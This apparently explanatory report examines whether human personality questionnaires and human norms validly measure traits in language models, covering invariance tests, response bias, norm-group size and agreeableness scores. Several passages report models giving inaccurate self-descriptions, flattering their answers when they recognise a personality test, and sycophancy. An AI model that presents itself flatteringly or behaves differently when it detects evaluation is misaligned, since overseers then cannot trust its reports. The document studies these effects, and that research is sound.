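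The second experiment tested the structure of the 60-item BFI-2. Such a test requires respondents who differ, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, even at a temperature of 1. Sühr and colleagues therefore had each model answer as 100 short personas, such as a vegan who practises yoga daily. In a version without personas, they varied the responses by fixing the answer to the first item and letting the model answer the other 59.

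People's answers to the BFI-2 fall into five clear blocks, one per trait. None of the three models produced this pattern, with or without personas. With personas, the five-trait structure had a CFI of .53 to .58 for GPT-4 and .24 to .36 for the other two. Without personas, the calculation did not reach a solution. Because the models did not show the five-trait structure, Sühr and colleagues did not test whether loadings and intercepts were equal.

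Human answers to the 50-item questionnaire had a CFI of .71, also far below .95, so missing that threshold doesn't by itself separate models from people. The BFI-2, which divides each trait into three narrower parts, gives better evidence of a difference. When the analysis treated each trait as a single block, GPT-4's answers fitted about as well as people's (.78 and .79). When it took the narrower parts into account, the human fit rose to .90 and GPT-4's fell to .55.

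Standard reliability figures would not have revealed the problem. When each model answered all the items in one conversation, internal consistency averaged .92 for GPT-4 and .94 for Llama 2, compared with .87 for people.

But the experiment shows only that GPT-4 with personas did not reproduce how traits vary across a human population. A norm-referenced score usually describes a model answering as itself, which makes the model a single respondent. Invariance is a property of groups, so testing it for such scores requires answers from many different models rather than from one model playing many people.

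### What newer models have shown

Later work has also mostly used simulated respondents, and models have improved at the first step. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) found that GPT-4 with generic personas had loadings comparable to people's on four of the five traits. On the fifth, neuroticism, all but one of the loadings were below .40.

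Zhang and Ma had four newer models answer two Big Five questionnaires in the role of real people, giving the models varying amounts of information about each person. On the first questionnaire, Google's Gemma 4 31B reproduced the five groups of items no matter how much information it had, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in only one condition. No model's answers had the same loadings as people's answers. The loadings differed for more than half of the items, often because the simulated answers followed the trait more closely than human answers do.

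On the second questionnaire, fewer than half of the loadings differed. But the human answers to that questionnaire did not form five clean groups either, and Zhang and Ma had to leave out items to find a structure that people and models shared. Leaving out items makes the comparison fairer but narrows how much of the trait is measured.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared loadings for 37 models on four work-related scales. They used a similarity index on which 1 means identical patterns, and shuffled the item labels 500 times to estimate how high the index would be by chance.

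| Scale | Average similarity to people | Expected by chance | Models above chance (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .83 | .37 | 30 |
| Work engagement | .86 | .76 | 27 |
| Engagement with change at work | .80 | .71 | 20 |
| Attitudes to change at work | .77 | .73 | 16 |

The other seven models gave no usable solution on work performance, so every model that could be compared passed. Work engagement has the highest similarity in the table, but a random match would have scored nearly as high. A tester who reported only the similarity would have ranked the two scales in the wrong order.

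Among the simulated employees, two-thirds of the pairs of subscales were also too closely related to count as separate, compared with one-third among the real employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attempted a formal invariance check, but the calculations did not converge reliably.

At least the best simulators can now reproduce the structure of human personality, so the blanket claim that models can't is out of date. But equal loadings between people and models remain rare, and none of these studies established equal intercepts, which are necessary for assigning a model a human percentile.

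### The argument against human tests for AI

In their position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025, revised May 2026), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot had died.

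To build a personality test, psychologists observe how people differ, propose traits that would explain the differences, write items for those traits, and test the items on a sample of people. The intended population for the BFI-2 was English-speaking adults. A model given the finished test still gets a score, but this process doesn't show that the traits or the factor loadings apply outside that population.

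One example is the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", whose loading on openness was .60 in a sample of 470 people and .25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. These loadings are standardised, so squaring them gives the share of variation in the answers that openness accounts for, which is 36 percent in people and about 6 percent in GPT-4.

This example is weaker than it looks, because a hundred runs of GPT-4 resemble one person taking the test a hundred times. If GPT-4's openness hardly changes between runs, it can't explain much of the variation in the answers, even if the item measures openness well. Sühr and colleagues had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, and they do not claim to have proved that models lack personality.

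Their objection to claims that models have "human-like" profiles is more convincing. In one large human sample, average trait scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A program that chooses the same option for every item also scores near 3 on any trait with equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items, so a model can easily score close to the human average without having a personality. If a model scores far from the average, a proponent can say that it has a different personality, so no result would count against the claim.

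### The replies

Serapio-García and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models and found high reliability on a 300-item questionnaire. Sühr and colleagues conceded in 2023 that a longer test or better models might give better results than theirs. But a reliable questionnaire can still have unequal intercepts between people and models. The chatbot that always has time for others could give exactly the same answers every day and still score half a point too high.

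Models may also answer consistently because they recognise which items resemble one another. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring how likely models were to generate replies that express different values in a range of scenarios. A model with a stable disposition should favour replies expressing the same value across scenarios, but the models' probabilities showed no such pattern. Human raters' scores for the same replies did show one, so the set of replies does not explain its absence in the models. However, the probability of an exact reply also depends on its phrasing, which could hide a weak disposition.

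Others point out that personality scores predict what models write. In the studies that Zierahn and colleagues review, prompting a model to have a certain personality changed its social media posts, its essays and the risks it took. But the prompt could change both the score and the behaviour, much as an actor can play a rude character both in an interview and on stage. In studies that compared self-reported traits with behaviours such as honesty or sycophancy, the traits did not consistently predict these behaviours.

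Even if a test's scores predicted chatbots' behavior well, that wouldn't be enough to justify using human norms. Agreeableness scores could correctly predict which of two chatbots will be more accommodating and still exaggerate how accommodating both are compared with people.

Bai, Huang and colleagues argue in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) that critics demand too much of models, since human groups from different cultures often fail invariance tests too. They consider it "trivial and irrelevant" to judge a model's ability to simulate personality this way. That is a reasonable argument about simulation, because a model that imitates people well could fail for the same reasons that a real population does. But it doesn't justify using human percentiles for models, because comparing the averages of two human groups also becomes doubtful when they fail the test.

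The most modest answer is to avoid claiming that a score measures a trait in the model. Barua, Brase and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychology of GPT-4*, say that their tests assess the personality a user perceives in GPT-4, which the model may or may not have. Zierahn and colleagues reject the idea that models have human-like traits, but allow that the tests might describe patterns of interaction. Shao and colleagues likewise present their comparison with humans as descriptive.

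Even a purely descriptive score depends on grouping the items sensibly. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) applied a short version of the BFI-2 to conversational agents and found no interpretable set of traits. Seven items belonged to no factor, reliability was low, and participants found the questionnaire less suitable than one designed for artificial personality. If "agreeableness" items don't group together when they describe chatbots, their average is hard to interpret. Reporting the individual answers would avoid this problem.

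### The same problem among models

Even when only models are compared, the same score may not mean the same thing. Sühr and colleagues give an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal questions would raise its average considerably, but it would be absurd to say its general intelligence had risen. Similarly, a developer could train an assistant to say that it enjoys conversations, which would raise its score on a few warmth items without making its replies any warmer.

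Plisiecki and colleagues tested invariance between base and post-trained models on the Pinocchio Inventory. Each of the 183 models answered as itself rather than as a persona. To keep the calculation manageable, they averaged the 48 items into 12 groups by topic and compared the groups' loadings.

| | Average loading in base models | Average loading in post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Scale A (distress, flaws and risky claims) | .61 | .70 |
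| Scale B (warmth, absorption and meaning) | .65 | .64 |

Forcing all the loadings to be equal in base and post-trained models increased the misfit by 37.4, whereas chance alone would produce an increase of about 12. An increase this large would occur by chance about once in 5,000 times, so Plisiecki and colleagues rejected equal loadings. The loadings differed mainly on scale A, where an answer about distress or laziness is a weaker indicator of a base model's general level than of a post-trained model's.

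The structure fit poorly even before the loadings were considered, with a CFI of only .83 for base models and .89 for post-trained ones. Among base models, the two scales did not separate properly and looked more like one general tendency to claim an inner life. The base models' restricted answer format may also have contributed to these problems.

Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that their main finding, the average rise of .20 on B after post-training, rests on comparable measurement because the loadings on B are nearly equal. Similar loadings do not fully support this conclusion, because averages also depend on the intercepts, which this test did not cover. The scores did rise, but part of the rise could come from post-trained models agreeing more readily with certain items at the same underlying level of B.

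Equal loadings would also be of limited use if the items mostly measured answering habits. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) attributes 81 to 90 percent of the variation between 56 models to such habits.

### What a tester can say without invariance

Some statements about a score need no invariance because they concern only answers or observed behaviour.

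| Statement | What it requires | Safe without invariance? |
|---|---|---|
| The model agreed with eight of the ten agreeableness items. | The model's answers | Yes |
| Its raw score is higher than those of 80 percent of this human sample. | The same items and scoring | Yes |
| Among the models tested, those with higher scores gave in to users more often. | Behaviour data from those models | Yes |
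| Agreeableness affects how the items are answered as strongly in models as in people. | Equal structure and loadings | No |
| The model is more agreeable than most other assistants. | Equal structure, loadings and intercepts across assistants | No |
| The model is more agreeable than 80 percent of people. | Equal structure, loadings and intercepts in models and people | No |

A gap between models and people can still be informative after a failed invariance test if it is too large for the measurement error to explain. In research that Contreras cites, models' answers shifted by up to 1.2 SDs towards the socially desirable end as they answered more items in a row. If a 1.2 SD shift were the only source of error, it would put a respondent with an average trait level at the 88th percentile, so it could fully explain a z-score of 0.83. A z-score of 3.0 would shrink to 1.8, which is still at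 the 96th percentile.

Shao and colleagues put each item in a fresh conversation, which prevents this build-up. Even then, a chatbot can agree that it takes time out for others because it has nothing else to do.

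## Whether differences between models are traits or answering habits

If every model overstates its agreeableness by the same amount, the error cancels when a tester compares them. It doesn't cancel if each model has its own answering habit. Suppose two models are equally agreeable, but one leans towards "agree" whatever the statement and the other leans towards "disagree". On a questionnaire where most statements resemble "I am kind", the first model will rank well above the second.

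A model's rank among other models is informative only if the models differ on the trait by more than measurement error and answering habits could produce. Meyer and colleagues argue that models mostly don't differ that much on questionnaires written for humans. Other researchers have found differences between models that a habit of agreeing can't explain, though it is less clear that these differences are personality traits.

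### Separating the trait from the habit

Reverse-keyed items help distinguish a trait from a habit of agreeing. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Neuroticism raises agreement with the first item and lowers agreement with the second, while a habit of agreeing raises agreement with both.

Meyer and colleagues write this as a pair of equations. For a respondent with trait level θ and response bias b, on a scale with midpoint m, the expected answers are:

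forward-keyed item = θ + b

reverse-keyed item = (2m − θ) + b

Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. This gives an estimate of each from the respondent's average answers, with the reverse-keyed answers left unflipped:

trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

A hypothetical model X averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed agreeableness items and 2.8 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 2.8) / 2 = 3.7, and its bias toward agreeing is (4.2 + 2.8) / 2 − 3 = 0.5. Sühr and colleagues' measure of agree bias is twice this number. A second hypothetical model, Y, tends to disagree.

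| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Bias | Score on forward items only | Score on reverse items only | Score on equal numbers of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 4.2 | 2.8 | +0.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Model Y | 3.6 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

X scores as more agreeable than Y on forward-keyed items, but Y scores higher on the other two versions. A tester could therefore put X ahead by using only forward-keyed items.

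The same reasoning works for a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with the forward-keyed items will agree less with the reverse-keyed ones, so the two means will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. With r as that correlation, the share of the systematic differences that comes from bias is:

bias share = (1 + r) / 2

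### 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 post-trained models and compared their answers with existing answers from 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. They presented each item in a new conversation at temperature 0. Between 40 and 60 percent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed.

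| Trait | Correlation of forward and reverse means, people | Same, models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 |

For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 − .82) / 2 = 9 percent among people and (1 + .68) / 2 = 84 percent among models. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models.

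The model figures depend on which models are in the pool. Five of the 56 each answered all 300 items with the same number, which is pure response bias. Without them, the correlations fall to between +.55 and +.74, which corresponds to bias shares of 78 to 87 percent. Among the open-weight models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait.

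The commercial models showed less bias. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse means still correlated positively, but ten models are too few for a firm estimate. A company choosing among leading commercial assistants probably faces less bias than the headline figure suggests.

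The bias runs in both directions, with some models leaning towards "agree" and others towards "disagree", so chatbots' eagerness to please alone would not explain it. Meyer and colleagues leave its cause open.

Some scores are also still usable when the bias share is large, because the bias cancels on a balanced scale, as it does for X and Y in the last column of their table. The more serious problem is that, once the bias cancels, the models' trait estimates are close together near the midpoint.

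The method assumes that the bias is the same on both kinds of item. A model that understands forward-keyed items but misreads some reverse-keyed ones would break that assumption. Suppose X has a trait level of 4.2 and no habit of agreeing, but averages 2.8 on reverse-keyed items instead of 1.8 because it misreads some of them. The formulas would give a trait of 3.7 and a bias of 0.5, and both would be wrong.

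*Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which tests models as simulated survey respondents, reports some sign of answering habits. Most of the "decision models" it covers agreed with reverse-keyed statements more than people did, while their averages on forward-keyed statements were closer to the human ones. One possible cause is that models handle words like "not" unreliably. To check this, Meyer and colleagues left out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, and the correlations changed by at most .08. Simple trouble with negation therefore doesn't explain the pattern, though subtler misreadings could.

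### Reliable scores from one-sided questionnaires

Response bias can also make a test look more reliable than it is. If nearly all the items are forward-keyed, a model's tendency to agree or disagree will raise or lower its scores on all of them together. The items will then correlate strongly with one another, which is what internal consistency measures.

Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks, five from the personality questionnaire and 24 on risk-taking. Among models, scales with a higher proportion of reverse-keyed items had lower average correlations between items (r = −.95). Scales with few or no reverse-keyed items had reliabilities of .85 to .96, which psychologists would normally call good or excellent, but consistency fell to around zero on balanced scales. Among people, the relationship was much weaker (r = −.41), and answers remained consistent on balanced scales. Changing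 the prompt format, the order of the options or the method of extracting answers made little difference to the result for models.

Repeating the test doesn't distinguish traits from answering habits either, because a habit can be just as repeatable as a trait. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), the model Scout gave the same answer to a repeated item about 93 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent for people. It also contradicted itself on about 21 percent of opposing personality items.

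The Pinocchio Inventory is also vulnerable to a bias toward agreeing, since only 4 of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed. A bias of b therefore shifts a score by b × (20 − 4) / 24, or two-thirds of b. A model with a bias of .15 on the 0-to-1 scale would score .10 too high. On scale A, that would move a model from the median of the post-trained norms to about the 87th percentile. Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that raw scores correlate at about .6 with a tendency to agree with contradictory statements.

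Yet their scales can't be measuring only a habit of agreeing. A and B have the same mix of forward- and reverse-keyed items, so that habit alone would rank the models in the same order on both. But in the open-weight sample, A and B correlated at only .36, and the correlation fell to .03 once Plisiecki and colleagues statistically removed the habit. The habit explains the overlap between the scales, but not what each measures separately. The correction is rough, though, because their index of the habit rests on only four items.

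### A small spread and one desirable profile

Even if models had no habit of agreeing with items, norms would be of little use if models hardly differed. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) examined whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires make sense for language models. The original items did not meet their standard, but versions adapted for models could meet it. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores.

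How damaging this is depends on what makes up the other 97 percent. If it were all random variation between runs, a single score would give almost no information about a model, but the tester could average many runs. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 60 runs would have a reliability of 60 × .03 / (1 + 59 × .03) = .65. If most of the 97 percent instead came from systematic differences between traits, for example because nearly all models score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, the models' ranks could be quite repeatable. The differences between models would still be small compared with the other differences in the data.

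The second finding is harder to correct for. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least .92. At a correlation of .92, one trait accounts for about 85 percent of the variation in another, so separate norm tables for the four would rank the models in almost the same order. A buyer who knew a model's percentile on one of them would learn little from the other three.

Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training seemed to shift scores systematically towards socially desirable traits. This could help explain the merging, because if some developers train their models more strongly than others towards flattering self-descriptions, scores on all the flattering traits will rise and fall together across models.

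The method of Meyer and colleagues would not detect flattering self-description. A model whose training rewarded kind-sounding answers would agree with "I am kind" and disagree with "I insult people", just as a kind model would, so the formulas would count its answers as trait. Part of the 10 to 19 percent that isn't response bias may therefore be flattering self-description rather than a difference in how the models treat people. Telling the two apart requires observing how the models behave.

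### Stable profiles and observed behaviour

Shao and colleagues found that a classifier could identify which of nine models had completed a questionnaire about 81 to 83 percent of the time from the item answers alone, compared with 11 percent for guessing. But a model that always leans towards "agree" would also be easy to identify, so this result doesn't establish that the models differ in traits rather than answering habits.

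Contreras compared self-description with behaviour. Each of 25 models completed a 300-item questionnaire about chatbot habits 30 times. The answers formed five groups, and the models' scores on all five were stable, correlating at .965 or more across runs. Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. Three AI judges rated all the replies for the same five qualities, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

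| Comparison across the 25 models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Human ratings and AI judges' ratings | .51 |
| Self-reports and human ratings | .09 |
| Self-reports and AI judges' ratings | .13 |

The first row supports developing norms for models. People and AI judges agreed moderately well about which models were more cautious or more original, so there are visible differences to measure. The second row is evidence against relying on questionnaires to measure them. Error in the human ratings alone doesn't explain the average correlation of .09, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78.

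People rated guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests, more reliably than any other quality, but the models' self-reports did not match those ratings (the correlation was −.14). Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it nearly two SDs more guarded than average. Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of .40. With only 25 models, none of the five correlations was clearly different from zero.

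The mismatch probably arises because training shapes how a model describes itself and how it behaves somewhat separately. The items were about chatbot habits, so the mismatch can't come from asking a model about parties or belongings. Unstable answers can't explain it either.

### Individuality in word ratings

Better evidence of differences beyond response bias comes from a much simpler task. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how arousing, concrete or moral each word is. Each model gave every rating five times, which produced 74.9 million ratings in all. (Wulff also worked on the study by Meyer and colleagues.)

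Because every model rated the same words repeatedly, Kriegmair and Wulff could divide each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + random variation

The word term is the part of a rating that all the models share, such as rating "murder" as less moral than "charity". The model term is response bias, such as one model rating everything half a point higher. The model × word term is individuality, and it is positive when a model rates a word higher than the word and model terms together would predict.

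On average, agreement about words accounted for 32.1 percent of the variance and individuality for 16.9 percent. Response bias and random variation made up the rest. Without real individuality, chance would have produced an individuality share of less than 0.04 percent. The individual deviations also formed a pattern across scales. A model's deviations on 13 of the scales predicted its deviations on the fourteenth 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' deviations did.

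Models differ in ways that a uniform answering habit doesn't explain, but these differences are hard to turn into a personality norm. A trait score averages over many items, and most word-by-word deviations cancel out in the average. For example, one model might rate "knife" as more masculine than other models do and "ladder" as less masculine, without scoring higher or lower overall.

Individuality also varied widely between scales, from 34.0 percent for whether a word is associated with men or women to 4.8 percent for how pleasant the word is. Pleasantness is the scale closest to a judgement of good and bad, so the strong agreement there fits the finding that models give similar, socially desirable answers about themselves. Kriegmair and Wulff don't yet know whether the deviations predict what models do in conversation.

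### How alike models are when there is no rating scale

A habit of agreeing can't affect scores on a test without a rating scale. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Most models answered each prompt eight times. The tree prompt has hundreds of correct answers, but 95 percent of the replies were "oak". For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of the replies.

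For 14 categories, Parikh could compare the models with a human sample on equal terms by counting each model's most frequent answer as one vote. The top answer took 75 percent of the models' votes, compared with 34 percent of people's. The people were American students who, in about 2004, listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only their first answer. This difference in procedure makes the size of the gap uncertain. A more varied human sample would probably widen it.

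Models also differed on the same test in how conventional they were. Parikh scored each model, in bits, by how surprising its answers were given the other models' answers. Each extra bit means that a model's answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional at 1.00 bits and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least at 5.30. When Parikh split the categories at random into two halves, the rankings from the two halves typically correlated at .87. Conventionality therefore carried over well from one set of questions to another, much as a trait would.

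Some of the difference between models comes from settings. Parikh retested 25 models with extended reasoning turned off, and their average rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits. Several of the least conventional models also became much more conventional at temperature 0. Norms for this trait would have to specify the settings, because changing them could move a model far up or down the ranking.

### A narrow norm group magnifies small gaps

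When models are this alike, small differences produce large z-scores. Suppose a tester runs a model once and it scores 0.1 points above its norm group's average, but scores from repeated runs of the same model have an SD of 0.07 points.

| SD of the norm group | z for a gap of 0.1 | Percentile | Percentile range allowing for measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 84th | 34th to 99th |
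| 0.7 | 0.14 | 56th | 48th to 63rd |

The measurement error is 0.07 points in both rows, but it accounts for about half of the variance in the narrow group's scores and only 1 percent in the wide group's. Reliability is therefore about .51 in the narrow group and .99 in the wide group.

Averaging 20 runs would cut the error to about 0.016 points and make the 84th percentile ranking much more reliable, but it would not reduce response bias, which repeats in every run. On a questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items, a bias of 0.1 points is enough to move a model from the middle of a group with an SD of 0.1 to the 84th percentile.

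### How uncertain is a percentile?

The norm group adds sampling error, because a different sample of models would have given different norms. *UK population norms for the modified dental anxiety scale with percentile calculator* distinguishes this from measurement error. Measurement error is uncertainty about what the respondent would score on another occasion, while sampling error is uncertainty about where the respondent's current score stands in the population.

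If a proportion p of N independent norm-group members score below a given value, the standard error of that proportion is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

Claude Opus 4.7 had the eighth-lowest score on scale A among 41 served models, so seven of the 41, or 17 percent, scored lower. The standard error is √(.17 × .83 / 41) = .059, or about 6 percentile points. A range of two standard errors on either side runs from about the 5th to the 29th percentile.

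This simple range works badly in small groups and at the extremes. If a model has the lowest score of all, p and the standard error are both 0, which wrongly implies certainty that no model anywhere scores lower. Human norms can have the same problem, and *National Norms and Differential Item Functioning Tests of the Parent-Report MFQ* uses the Agresti–Coull method to avoid it. For a 95 percent range, the method in effect adds about two imaginary members who score below the value and two who score above it. Opus 4.7 then has 9 of 45 members below it, and its range is from about the 8th to the 32nd percentile. The range for the lowest of 41 models extends to about the 10th percentile.

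Makers of human tests can usually narrow the range by testing more people. *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores* simulated norms for two tests and concluded that about 1,000 respondents give reasonable precision for similar data. With 1,000 independent respondents, the standard error at the 17th percentile would be 1.2 points instead of 6. But there may not be 1,000 distinct models worth including.

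Related models widen the range further. Plisiecki and colleagues estimate that model series accounts for 16 to 22 percent of the variance in scores. If the 41 models came in groups of four with a similarity of .20 within each group, the design effect would be 1 + .20 × 3 = 1.6. The 41 models would then provide about as much information as 26 independent ones, and the standard error would rise from 6 points to more than 7. Significance tests are also less reliable with small panels. According to *GYROval*, a test that should give a false positive 5 percent of the time does so 8 to 12 percent of the time with panels of 11 to 20 models.

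All this assumes that the norm group is a sample from a larger population of models. A buyer whose shortlist is exactly those 41 models has tested the whole population, so the rank "eighth lowest" has no sampling error. If the market had 60 such models and the tester had sampled 41 of them at random, the standard error would be about 3 points rather than 6. The 6-point figure applies to claims about assistants in general, including those not yet released, provided the new ones resemble the old.

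## When a model counts as unusually agreeable

Psychologists use "agreeable" to mean kind and cooperative, not prone to agreeing. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) describes agreeable people as tending to be empathetic, patient and trusting, and to restrain hostile impulses. Shao and colleagues gave nine models a 50-item questionnaire, whose items appear in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025). The questionnaire measures agreeableness with statements such as "I sympathize with others' feelings" and "I have a soft heart", and with reverse-keyed ones such as "I insult people". None of these statements is about going along with other people's opinions.

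Agreeableness and sycophancy are related but distinct. A doctor can sympathise with a patient and still refuse to prescribe antibiotics. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), models played characters who differed in agreeableness, and in 9 of 13 models the more agreeable characters were also more sycophantic. In another, GPT-OSS 20B, they were less sycophantic. A high agreeableness score is therefore a reason to test a model for sycophancy, but it can't replace the test.

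### One score, two norm groups

Shao and colleagues chart the models' agreeableness scores but don't list them, so the numbers below are invented. They follow the pattern in the charts, where models score higher than people and vary less. Suppose one model scores 4.2, and the other eight score 3.9, 4.4, 4.4, 4.5, 4.5, 4.6, 4.6 and 4.7. The human adults are the same as in the earlier example.

| Norm group (invented numbers) | Mean | SD | z for a score of 4.2 | Members who score lower |
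|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human adults | 3.70 | 0.60 | +0.8 | 80% |
| The other eight models | 4.45 | 0.24 | −1.0 | 1 of 8 |
| The same models without the lowest | 4.53 | 0.11 | −3.0 | 0 of 7 |

As before, whether the model counts as unusually agreeable depends on the norm group. The last row also shows why eight models make a poor norm group. Leaving out one model triples the z-score, because that model accounted for most of the group's spread.

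The real data could be just as sensitive to the choice of norm group. Agreeableness was among the traits that differed most between the nine models, and some of the largest gaps were between Doubao-Seed-1.8 and either Kimi-K2 or Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. A norm group with all three of these models would have a much larger SD than one without them.

Even if the eight models were a random sample from a normal distribution, the SD of all such models could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds of the sample's SD to twice as large. That alone would allow a z-score from −0.5 to −1.5. But the models aren't a random sample. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly identical profiles, so a tester who scores one of them against the other eight is partly comparing it with a near-duplicate.

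The tester should also leave the model being scored out of its own norm group. In a group of n members, no member's z-score can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.67 for nine models. A model in a group of nine could therefore never score three SDs from the group's average, however extreme its answers were.

A larger group would probably still have a narrow spread. *AI Psychometrics*, which used a 120-item questionnaire, also found that current models converge on a shared profile, with some differences between model families.

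### When the model can tell that it is a personality test

Part of the gap between models and people may come from social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4 scored 3.64 on agreeableness when given one item at a time and 4.41 when given 20, a rise of 1.20 human SDs. Its other scores also moved in the flattering direction; neuroticism, for example, fell from 2.87 to 2.02.

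If the human average were 3.7, as in the invented example, the larger batches would move GPT-4 from about the 46th percentile to the 87th. So a tester could call the same model ordinary or unusually agreeable depending on how many items went into each prompt.

Salecha and colleagues suspected that the models detected they were being tested. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify five items as part of a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 did so only 45 percent of the time, and its scores shifted less than GPT-4's. Another possible explanation is that a model with 20 items in context keeps its answers consistent with one another. But GPT-4's scores also shifted when the prompt contained a single item and mentioned that it came from a Big Five survey. This had about the same effect as presenting five items at once.

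Recognising the test can't fully explain the shift in scores. Claude 3 recognised the test as reliably as GPT-4, yet with ten items per prompt Claude 3 Opus's scores moved by 0.62 SDs and GPT-4's by 1.06. A habit of agreeing doesn't fully explain the shift either, since about half of it remained when Salecha and colleagues reworded every item to be reverse-keyed.

Shao and colleagues put each item in a fresh conversation but named the questionnaire in the prompt, so if newer models react as GPT-4 did, the models' agreeableness scores may include some of this shift. The people in the human sample also knew they were taking a personality test, but they took it on a website and had little to gain from a good score.

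In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested nine newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered as 50 invented people, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. On ordinary rating scales, every model scored more desirably on all five traits when told to make a good impression.

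This result shows that newer models can shift their answers on request. It doesn't replicate the earlier result, in which GPT-4 shifted its answers without being asked. The effect sizes also aren't comparable, because Okada and colleagues divided each average shift by the SD of the shifts across the 50 invented people, while Salecha and colleagues divided by the SD of human scores.

Okada and colleagues also tried a format that makes flattering answers harder to give. They paired almost equally desirable statements about different traits, and the model had to choose which described it better and by how much. All 45 shifts (five traits in nine models) were statistically significant with rating scales, but only four were with pairs. Testers can't score the paired answers against existing human data from rating scales, so people would have to take the paired version first to provide norms.

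### Job applicants as a norm group

Most human norms come from people who had little reason to make themselves look good. An assistant is in a position more like a job applicant's, because developers train it to give answers that people approve of. If applicants exaggerate their good qualities about as much as assistants do, an assistant that seems unusually agreeable compared with ordinary adults might seem normal compared with applicants.

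Some employers would find it natural to compare a chatbot with job applicants. For example, a company that gives personality tests to help desk candidates already has their scores and would probably use them for the comparison.

The difference applicant norms would make depends on how much applicants exaggerate. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies that compared applicants with other people. Applicants scored 0.45 SDs higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. *Comparing Job Applicants to Non-applicants Using an Item-level Bifactor Model* (Anglim, Morse and colleagues, 2017) gives the gap on agreeableness as 0.16.

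People who apply for jobs may differ in personality from people who don't, so these gaps could partly be real. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, avoided this problem by combining 20 studies in which the same people took a test twice, once as applicants and once with nothing at stake. Their scores as applicants were moderately higher and varied slightly less. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) gives the differences as 0.59 SDs for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion.

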